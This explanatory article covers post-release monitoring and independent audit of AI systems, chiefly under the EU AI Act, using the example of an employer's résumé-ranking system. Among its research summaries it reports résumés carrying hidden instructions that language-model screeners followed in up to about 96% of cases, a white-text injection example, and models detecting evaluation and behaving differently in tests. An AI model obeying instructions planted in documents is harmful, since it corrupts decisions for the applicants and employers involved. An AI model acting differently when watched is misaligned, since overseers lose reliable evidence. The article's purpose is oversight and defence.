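# Monitoring and Independent Audit of Deployed AI Systems Under National Law

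## What does it mean to monitor and audit an AI system after release?

Monitoring an AI system after release means measuring how it behaves in real use. Auditing it means examining the system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria stated in advance. Both supplement the tests that developers run before release, which have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that controlled conditions leave out much of what happens in real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in real use.

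### An employer buys a ranking system

Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for each vacancy and buys a system to rank them. The system scores each application out of 100 and lists the applicants from highest to lowest. Recruiters still choose whom to interview, but on busy days few of them read to the bottom of the list. Before the sale, the system's developer tested it on old applications that experienced recruiters had graded, and the ranking matched their grades well.

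Under the EU's AI Act, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. According to *Article 3* of the Act, a provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

A large AI company usually trains the language model that reads the applications and rents the software company access to it. Some laws class the AI company as a frontier developer if its training runs exceed a set amount of computing power. The language model is the AI model, the trained component. The AI system is the whole product the recruiters use: the model, the written instructions sent to it with each application, the rule that turns its answer into a score, and the screen.

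The distinction matters because the same model can be safe in one system and unsafe in another. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models as résumé screeners, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. Some résumés contained instructions to favour the candidate, which the models followed in up to about 96% of cases. When the researchers set out the permission rules and clearly separated the résumé text from the system's own instructions, the rate could fall below 6%. They conclude that readiness for use depends on the configured system, not the model alone. Yet in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

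### Why the test result goes out of date

Two things now happen to the employer. The applicants change, and then the model does.

Drift is a change, after testing, in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the link between inputs and desired outputs changes. Data drift occurs if the employer opens a branch abroad and receives CVs in an unfamiliar format. If applicants start writing their cover letters with a chatbot, concept drift is likely too, because a letter that closely matches the job advert no longer tells the employer much about the applicant.

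There is good evidence of this from a real labour market. In April 2023 the online work platform Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a one-click tool for drafting cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied about five million letters from the months before and after. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer called back fell by 52%, with the drop appearing within the first month. Employers gave more weight to workers' past records instead. Callbacks reflect employers' reactions, not applicants' ability, so the figure does not directly measure ranking errors. Still, a system tuned on letters from early 2023 would have kept giving weight to a signal that employers had largely stopped trusting. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same platform to estimate how such a change could affect hiring. In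 its simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

All of this can happen without any change to the software. Scores can also change when the AI company replaces its model with a newer one. The size of that change is hard to predict in general, but *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) gives some indication. Google's "slow" Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower, on average, than its "fast" one. Although these models were offered at the same time and were not successive versions, switching between them could reorder a shortlist.

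The employer may not hear about the switch. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents. From May 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran several successive models under the same product name. The software company's test report may therefore describe a model that is no longer used to screen applications.

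The original test may also have proved less than it seemed to. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited their own CV sorter, which runs on a national platform for academic jobs. Their test set held 300 artificial CVs in four grades of quality. The language model that wrote them had made the better candidates' CVs longer, so counting characters was enough to put all 75 of the best at the top. They produced a new set with CVs of similar length, and the tool still saved reading time. But now the candidates could be sorted almost perfectly by counting the publication venues in each CV that the job advert had named. A high score on either set alone could have come from a very crude shortcut.

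### Three layers of oversight

Oversight of a system in use has three layers: the organisation checks itself, an independent party checks the organisation, and a public agency supervises both. For the ranking system, the work divides roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who holds the evidence | Who pays | Who can order a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checks | The AI company has the model and its change history; the software company has the instructions and test results; the employer has the applications and hiring decisions | Each company, from its own budget | The software company can alter or withdraw the system; the employer can change its settings or stop using it |
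| Independent audit | The auditor has what the companies hand over, plus the results of its own tests | Usually the company under audit | The auditor can recommend changes or refuse a favourable opinion, but cannot order anything |
| Public agency | The agency has complaints, incident reports and whatever the law lets it demand | Mostly the public, sometimes through fees on industry | The agency can order correction or removal where the law gives it that power |

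Self-checks include self-assessment and post-market monitoring. In self-assessment, an organisation compares its own system with legal requirements. Post-market monitoring is the EU's term for a provider collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out what needs correcting. In the hiring case, the software company is responsible for this monitoring, but the employer holds the most useful data, on who got the job and how they did.

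People further from an AI system's developer usually have less access to evidence about the system. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe this pattern in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Internal teams have white-box access, meaning that they can see the model's inner workings. Trusted outside auditors have partial access, and regulators have partial or full access. Researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users have black-box access, meaning that they see only inputs and outputs. The employer fits this scheme badly because it is checking its own use of the system but can see no more of the AI company's model than a member of the public can.

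Self-checks also persuade few outsiders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders do not regard these audits as independent. A third-party audit answers that objection if the auditor is independent of both the provider and the deployer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. That could include a colleague from another department.

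EU law has its own names for the outside bodies. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, which show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before sale. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or in certain regulated products. A market surveillance authority is the national agency that checks products already on sale. It may order a system's withdrawal, which keeps it from reaching more customers, or its recall, which takes it back from existing customers or disables it for them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and certain systems. A serious incident is a failure grave enough that the law requires a report, though the exact definition varies from law to law.

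### Audit, evaluation, certification and assurance

An evaluation tests what a model or system does, whether or not there is a standard for it to meet. If the employer sends 200 made-up applications through the ranking system and records the scores, it has carried out an evaluation. For this to be an audit, someone must also define acceptable scores and judge the results against them. Davis and colleagues draw the conditions of a traditional audit from aerospace: external and independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the level where the fault would occur. Under that last condition, a claim about the ranking system must be based on a test of that system, not of the language model.

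An audit's result can depend on the criteria it uses. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score meant the same thing for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analyses of the same data can conflict when nobody has settled the criterion.

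Certification is a formal statement by a certifying body that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Its value depends on the standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, so a certificate under it does not assure an employer that a system's rankings are accurate.

Assurance is the loosest of these terms and has two senses. Kim and colleagues borrow it from accounting to mean a review that covers both results and the processes behind them, continues throughout a system's life and aims at improvement. They use "audit" only for a check of results, mostly after release, but acknowledge that other authors use it for the whole review. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a level of assurance is how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. Auditors in other industries offer either "limited" assurance, which rests on lighter checks,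 or "reasonable" assurance, which requires more evidence. Two favourable audit reports on the ranking system could therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust.

### Good procedures, bad rankings

Auditors can examine how a company works, which the literature calls a process audit, or how its system behaves, which it calls a technology-oriented audit. The results of the two can conflict.

Suppose the employer has a sound written policy. A named manager is responsible for the system, a review takes place every quarter, and someone signs off each update that the software company announces. An auditor of procedures finds every signature in place and reports no faults. But the AI company changed its model without announcing it, so nobody signed off the change, and the quarterly review still uses graded applications from before chatbots. The system fails when a tester submits new applications,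 because it ranks unqualified people with well-matched letters near the top.

An employer can also fail an audit even though its AI system passes its test. The system may rank this month's applicants well, but the employer keeps no logs, has put nobody in charge of the system and has no way to learn about updates. If the system later starts ranking applicants badly, nobody will be in a position to notice.

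So it seems sensible to do both, and Kim and colleagues built their method that way. They assume, rather than show, that good procedures produce good systems. They consider this premise widely accepted and say that testing it would require long studies across many fields.

### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which they drew from 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The categories overlap somewhat. For the ranking system, one instance of each might be:

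- Functionality, or whether the system still works as intended. Recruiters grade a sample of applications without seeing the scores, and the employer compares the two.
- Operations, or whether the service runs reliably. On the closing day for a popular vacancy the system slows down, and some applications reach recruiters with no score.
- Human factors, or how people and the system work together. Recruiters stop opening any file below twentieth place.
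- Security, or resistance to attack and misuse. An applicant hides a line of white text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks.
- Compliance, or adherence to laws, standards and policies. The employer checks its use of the system against employment law and the AI company's acceptable-use policy.
- Large-scale impacts, or effects that spread widely. Many employers use the same system, and people with a gap in their work history sink to the bottom of every list at once.

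No single employer could detect that last problem from its own records. The software company might, since it serves all the employers, and an agency that collects complaints might too.

A workshop participant asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and NIST lists this as an open question. The two cannot be distinguished by what they examine, since Vadlamani and colleagues classify audits using the same six categories. The more useful difference is that monitoring happens while the system is in use and is usually done by its operator, whereas an audit ends in a judgement that someone has to sign. This difference may also disappear, because Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to become continuous, with running statistical estimates of the risk that a system is breaking its limits.

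### Law, framework and contract

A duty to monitor or audit can come from binding law, a voluntary framework or a contract, and the source determines what happens if the employer ignores the duty.

Binding law applies whether or not a company agrees to it, and a public body or court can enforce it. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are binding, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has delayed them. The new deadlines are in 2027 and 2028, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. A company can drop a voluntary framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001, without breaking the law. Such a framework gains legal force if a statute refers to it or a customer writes it into a purchase agreement.

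A contract can fill gaps in the law, though it binds only its parties. The employer could ask for notice of every model change, access to the logs, and a right to bring in an auditor. Of these, notice matters most for testing. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write down what the system must do, test each update against those rules, and hold back any update that fails. This works if the employer can keep using the old version while it tests. If the model suddenly changes under the same name, the tests can only reveal the damage afterwards. The employer will then need the software company to have secured similar terms from the AI company.

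Contracts can also hinder outside evaluation. Of the nine model companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six have terms of service that either restrict benchmarking or forbid certain competitive uses in ways that may discourage such evaluation.

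## How can an organisation tell that a deployed system has gone wrong?

The clearest sign that a system has gone wrong is a rise in its error rate. Counting errors requires correct answers to compare against, and these often arrive late or not at all, so much of monitoring is a search for substitutes. For the employer with the ranking system, a complete programme might run as follows:

1. Choose measures and thresholds. The employer counts an error whenever the system and its recruiters disagree about whether an applicant deserves an interview. The rate starts at 5%, and a rise to 7% triggers an investigation.
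2. Log inputs and outputs. For each application the employer keeps the text, the score, the date and, if it can find out, the version of the model. EU law will require some logging for high-risk systems.
3. Obtain correct answers. Recruiters grade a random sample of applications every week without seeing the scores.
4. Test for change. The employer compares recent error rates, and the recent mix of applicants, with those from the first months of use.
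5. Investigate. Someone finds out whether the applicants, the model, the data feed or the recruiters' own standards have changed.
6. Correct or withdraw. The software company repairs the system or restores an earlier version, or the recruiters go back to reading every application.

### Why correct answers come late or never

Banks have long had to wait to find out whether their predictions were right. If a bank approves 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, about five should default. But the bank can't count the defaults until the outcome period ends, often after 12 months, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains.

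An organisation cannot directly check whether its system was right to reject an applicant. A bank does not learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and an employer does not learn how well the people it rejected would have done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the correct answer, or label, is available only for some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can check a prediction that he would have missed his court date. The paper also cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants misstated a model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Comparisons between AI systems and human decision-makers have the same weakness. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*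 that the data come from the decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

A hiring system could reject every good candidate with a gap in their work history, and the people it recommended could still perform very well. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of screening models from the vendor pymetrics, could not establish whether the applicants the models systematically rejected would have been effective in the jobs.

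Retraining a system on its own results can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every applicant would succeed, but the model accepts only the 10% who have a certain trait. The model would give the trait no weight if it could learn from everyone, but it gives the trait as much weight as it can because it learns only from the people it accepted. Nothing in the example drifts, so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. The paper proposes assuming a range of possible outcomes for these applicants and training the model against the worst case. In lending experiments, this did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

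A more direct remedy is to collect some of the missing answers by interviewing a few randomly chosen low-ranked applicants each month and recording how many the recruiters would have wanted. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) build a similar idea into the screening algorithm itself, which favours some candidates the firm knows little about in order to learn how good they are. Having recruiters grade applications is cheaper, but it only measures agreement with recruiters, who may make the same mistakes as the system.

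### How many graded cases a test needs

Even when an organisation has correct answers to compare with a system's outputs, it cannot tell from a small sample whether performance has really deteriorated or the results are bad luck. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals use formal hypothesis tests. A hospital would decide in advance how large a fall in performance it will tolerate, then test whether the actual fall is larger. The tolerable fall depends on a judgement about harm and cannot be determined by statistics alone.

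The employer wants to detect a rise in its error rate from 5% to 7%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of graded applications it needs in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.07 − 0.05)² ≈ 2,200

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle term reflects random variation in the two error rates. If the recruiters grade 50 applications a week, they need 44 weeks to establish the baseline and another 44 to show that the rate has risen.

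Smaller changes take far more graded cases to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,100 cases in each period. Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline among some patients, but checking subgroups separately also takes more cases. If one applicant in ten comes from abroad, a random sample needs 22,000 applications to include 2,200 from abroad. The employer can reduce this total by grading a larger share of the applications from abroad.

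A check that finds no failures does not rule out rare ones. If a check of 3,000 cases finds none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 1,000. A system that fails at that rate has about a 5% chance (0.999 to the power of 3,000) of passing the check, and if it handles 100,000 cases a month, it will fail about 100 times a month. The bound assumes that the 3,000 cases are a random sample of real use and that the checkers would recognise a failure.

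### Testing the inputs instead

Many organisations monitor a system's inputs because these are available immediately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and practitioner writing, divides tests for concept drift into those that track errors, which require knowing the correct answers, and those that compare distributions of data.

Banks' usual comparison is the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's current share, a, with its baseline share, e:

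PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Here Σ means the sum over all bins and ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel out a fall in another. For the experience of the employer's applicants, the calculation might look like this:

| Years of experience | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 20% | 10% | −0.10 | −0.693 | 0.069 |
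| 2 to 5 | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| 6 to 10 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| Over 10 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.127 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a higher PSI means a substantial change. By this measure, the employer's applicant pool has changed slightly.

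The rule ignores sample size, one of the criticisms that du Pisanie and colleagues review. With ten equal bins and only 100 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. With 10,000 applicants, the figure is about 0.001. An empty bin makes the index infinite. Ordinary significance tests have the opposite problem, because in a large sample they react to trivial changes. In one of the paper's examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

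A high population stability index (PSI) doesn't show why the data have changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats several recent enquiries about a customer as a sign of risk. When a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's file for marketing purposes, every customer looks riskier to the model, even though nobody's finances have changed.

The most serious limitation of the index is that it cannot detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Suppose that in the baseline period, 500 of an employer's 1,000 applicants have at least six years' experience, and 400 of those 500 suit the job. The employer then reorganises the job around new software. The next 1,000 applicants have exactly the same mix of experience, but only 250 of the 500 experienced ones are suitable. A system that recommends experienced people was wrong about a fifth of them before the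 change and is wrong about half of them after it. The PSI is still zero, because every a equals its e and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

Inputs can also change without doing harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that existing methods based on shifts in the data, or on disagreement between models, offer no guarantee against false alarms in such cases. A high PSI is a good reason to grade more applications, but an employer also needs to grade some routinely. If it graded them only after a high PSI, it would miss the effect of reorganising the job.

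### After an alarm

Automatic retraining is a common response to drift, but it can make the system worse. If a fault in the data feed has scrambled the inputs, the system learns from the scrambled data. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that retrains the model only if a drift test has given an alarm, enough correct answers have arrived, and the current model has measurably deteriorated. Otherwise, the procedure alerts a person and leaves the current model running. A retrained model first goes through a two-stage trial, and the procedure restores the old one if the new one performs worse.

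The procedure separates checks that need correct answers from checks that do not. The employer can notice within a day that half its CVs are arriving blank, but it may need months to learn that the system has started choosing the wrong people.

The experiments compared the cautious procedure with six simpler policies on 13 streams of data, and caution generally did not improve the results. When the penalty for retraining was low, frequent retraining worked best. When the penalty was no greater than that for a single wrong prediction, dropping the trial stage improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. With higher penalties, the cautious procedure beat three alternatives at once (retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing), but only on four streams and within a limited range of penalties. On the stream chosen to test its handling of corrupted data, it lost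 to policies that simply retrained.

These scores give every error the same weight. A hospital or an employer might accept a worse average to avoid one disastrous release. The employer also cannot retrain the model and depends on the software company to fix it. The law may also require a report to a public agency after a serious failure.

### Chatbots and agents

A recruiter can mark the score a ranking system gives each job application as right or wrong. A chatbot's answers are harder to check because it responds to almost any request in free text, and often no single answer is correct. Developers therefore look for particular kinds of bad conversation, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

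Because harmful conversations are rare, most of a classifier's alerts can be false even when it is quite accurate. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, or 100 in a million. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of those 100. If it also has a 1% false-alarm rate, it flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its 10,094 alerts are true. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

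*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers deal with this by using several layers. Fast filters screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers examine the flagged ones, and periodic reviews go back over the logs. If a second, equally accurate classifier checked the 10,094 alerts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 190 alerts would remain, of which 47% would be true. In practice, two similar classifiers will probably misread some of the same conversations.

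Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

Checking alerts by hand means reading private conversations, some of them with therapy apps. Removing names protects users only partly. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of activity can still identify someone. Summaries of many conversations protect users better but reveal less about what any one user intended.

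Providers may update a model without telling deployers, so a deployer that sees its chatbot's answers get worse may not know whether the model or the users changed. It can send the same test questions every week, asking each one several times because answers vary even when the model stays the same. A lasting change in the answers suggests that the model has changed.

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending emails and booking interviews. The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its errors are independent and it does not correct them. Each action may also look innocent on its own. Opening a file of applicants' addresses and sending an email are both normal, so a monitor has to connect the two to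 notice a leak. Several companies may hold the records it needs. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues at NIST give the broadest account of the practical obstacles. They held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 people. (These add up to 216, but the publication gives a total of more than 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the 87 papers by theme. Staff took notes but did not record the workshops, so the quotations are approximate.

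Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. They found it hard to set a baseline, or to decide how far a system could stray from it before someone had to act. Some did not know what to do when they found an anomaly. High-quality sets of correct answers were scarce, and records were scattered across the infrastructure.

Organisations may also lack the information they need to detect a problem. A model's developer often cannot see how customers use it. Privacy law or promises to business clients may prevent companies from sharing logs. Employers do not always know which AI tools their staff use, especially on personal accounts.

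Monitoring is expensive, particularly for long agent tasks, and so is hiring people qualified to do it. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Companies have little reason to publicise their own incidents, and one participant said that customers would not pay for monitoring unless they saw the need for it.

Problems in how people and systems work together took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected these problems. Their method is good for identifying what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot establish how often each obstacle causes a failure to go unnoticed or which obstacle would be easiest to remove. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, so the review leaves out later experience with agents.

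### What AI developers say they monitor

Sidhu and colleagues read the public safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers and recorded what each said about eight practices. Counting their entries gives the following totals:

| Practice | Clearly described | Vague or ambiguous | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
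| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Internal escalation and whistleblowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs after they leave the system | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Microsoft's framework clearly describes six practices, more than any other. Meta's contains only three vague commitments. OpenAI and Cohere both mention an incident response plan but give no operational details.

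The survey covers published promises, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Some entries are also debatable. The paper's summary lists bug bounties as part of xAI's disclosure programme, but its table marks that entry as ambiguous.

Most of the eight practices are also aimed at misuse, security flaws and dangerous outputs. They would do little to help the employer, whose model ranks the wrong people first without producing anything offensive or dangerous. Microsoft sells customers a tool for monitoring their own applications, but customers still have to supply the correct answers.

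## What does the European Union require after a system goes on the market?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime, correct faults, and repeat the pre-sale assessment after certain changes. Deployers have lighter duties. Most of these rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The software company behind the employer's ranking system therefore has about a year to prepare.

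### Is the ranking system high-risk?

An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. It also counts as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission stresses in its published answers to companies' questions that the system must match a specific use on the list, not just operate in one of these areas. The employment entry includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the ranking system matches.

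Under Article 6(3), a provider may still judge that its listed system is not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, spotting departures from past decisions without replacing human review, or preparing for an assessment. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format would probably qualify. But a listed system that profiles people, by automatically processing personal data to evaluate them, is always high-risk. The ranking system profiles applicants, so the software company cannot use the exemption.

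A provider can claim an exemption without outside approval, but it must record its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. In the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a set of slides for member states, the Commission described the safeguards against abuse. Authorities can demand the written reasons, override the classification and fine a provider that used the exemption to get round the rules, and anyone who suspects this can complain. The Commission had wanted to drop registration for exempt systems, but legislators kept it and shortened the entry. A provider must still name the condition it relies on but no longer has to summarise its grounds, so a researcher browsing the database won't see them.

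### What the provider prepares and who checks it

Monitoring compares a system with what its provider promised before the sale, so the software company's later duties depend on the documentation it prepares beforehand. Article 9 requires a risk management process that covers both normal use and foreseeable misuse and uses what monitoring later reveals. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing, handling data, changing the system, monitoring it and reporting incidents, and with named people responsible. The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years. This describes the design, data, test results, known limitations and any planned changes, and includes the monitoring plan. The system must be able to log events automatically.

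The provider then either carries out the conformity assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control, or goes to a notified body.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider checks its own procedures | The body assesses and approves them, and reviews later changes |
| Technical documentation | The provider examines its own file | The body examines it and can demand more evidence or run its own tests |
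| Data and model | No outsider needs to see them | The body can see the training and test data it needs, and the model itself as a last resort |
| Result | The provider signs a declaration of conformity | The body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for listed uses, and the provider signs a declaration |
| After the sale | The provider monitors the system | The provider monitors the system, and the body carries out periodic audits |

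Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions from biometric data. Their providers may still choose internal control if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and the courts go through internal control unless they use biometrics. Recital 125 of the Act describes this as an initial arrangement, because existing certifiers are experienced in product safety and these systems pose different risks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more uses.

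Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Under the amending law of 2026, a manufacturer does not have to bring in a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If product law lets the manufacturer assess its own product by following official standards, it may still do so, provided that it also follows standards covering all the AI requirements.

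The Act therefore relies almost entirely on self-assessment for the ranking system. The software company classifies the system, assesses it, signs the declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers it. It also designs the monitoring, interprets the results and decides whether an update calls for a new assessment. The Act never requires a third-party audit of the system, so an outsider will examine it only if an authority decides to or a customer insists.

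### Monitoring and correction

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider judge whether the system still meets the technical requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

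Article 72 sets no error threshold, sample size or schedule. The software company's plan could commit it to grading a random sample of applications every week and investigating when the error rate reaches 7%. The company could also plan to do much less. A plan to wait for customers to complain would be hard to call active or systematic, but between these extremes the provider has a lot of discretion.

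If the provider has reason to think that the system no longer complies, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. For example, if a software company learns through monitoring that its system scores qualified applicants from abroad too low, it might restore an earlier version and warn every employer that uses the product. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. Article 73 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

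### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires deployers to use and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. The employer must assign human oversight to competent, trained people and give them enough authority to carry it out. It must tell applicants that it uses the system to help make decisions about them. If it has reason to believe that the system poses a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authority.

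The employer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Gradual decline can take longer than that to detect. With 50 graded applications a week, the employer needs about 88 weeks to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7%. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could not check the early cases to find out what had changed.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A city council that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore carry out the assessment, although a private manufacturer using the same system to hire engineers is exempt. The council must describe how it will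 use the system, for how long and on whom, what harm could result, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

The 2026 amendment lets deployers meet part of this duty by referring to, or copying from, the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but warns that the cross-references could narrow it to data protection. In the council's case, a document about the security and storage of applicants' data might not consider whether people with gaps in their work history lose a fair chance of a job.

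### Later dates and late standards

The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses were due to start. It delayed those rules by 16 months and the rules for regulated products by a year. It also removed machinery from the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

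The preamble attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. European standards bodies write these "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. The Commission requested standards for the high-risk requirements in 2023 and again in 2025, but they were still behind schedule in the summer of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft. Five countries (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had fully notified their contact points for supervision, and three more had done so provisionally.

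The Commission has reminded member states that standards are voluntary, and it is preparing transitional guidelines for the areas with the longest delays. The software company can comply without a standard, but it will have to work out for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means for ranking applicants. Providers of biometric systems are affected more, because if neither harmonised standards nor the Commission's substitute specifications are available, they cannot use internal control and must have a notified body assess their systems.

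The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and guidance were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates, and the final law has them. Denmark also wanted guidance at least six months before the rules apply, but did not get this for monitoring plans. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before hiring systems must comply. According to the preamble, the change lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. It will probably also make it harder for authorities to compare providers' plans.

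### What has bound providers since August 2026?

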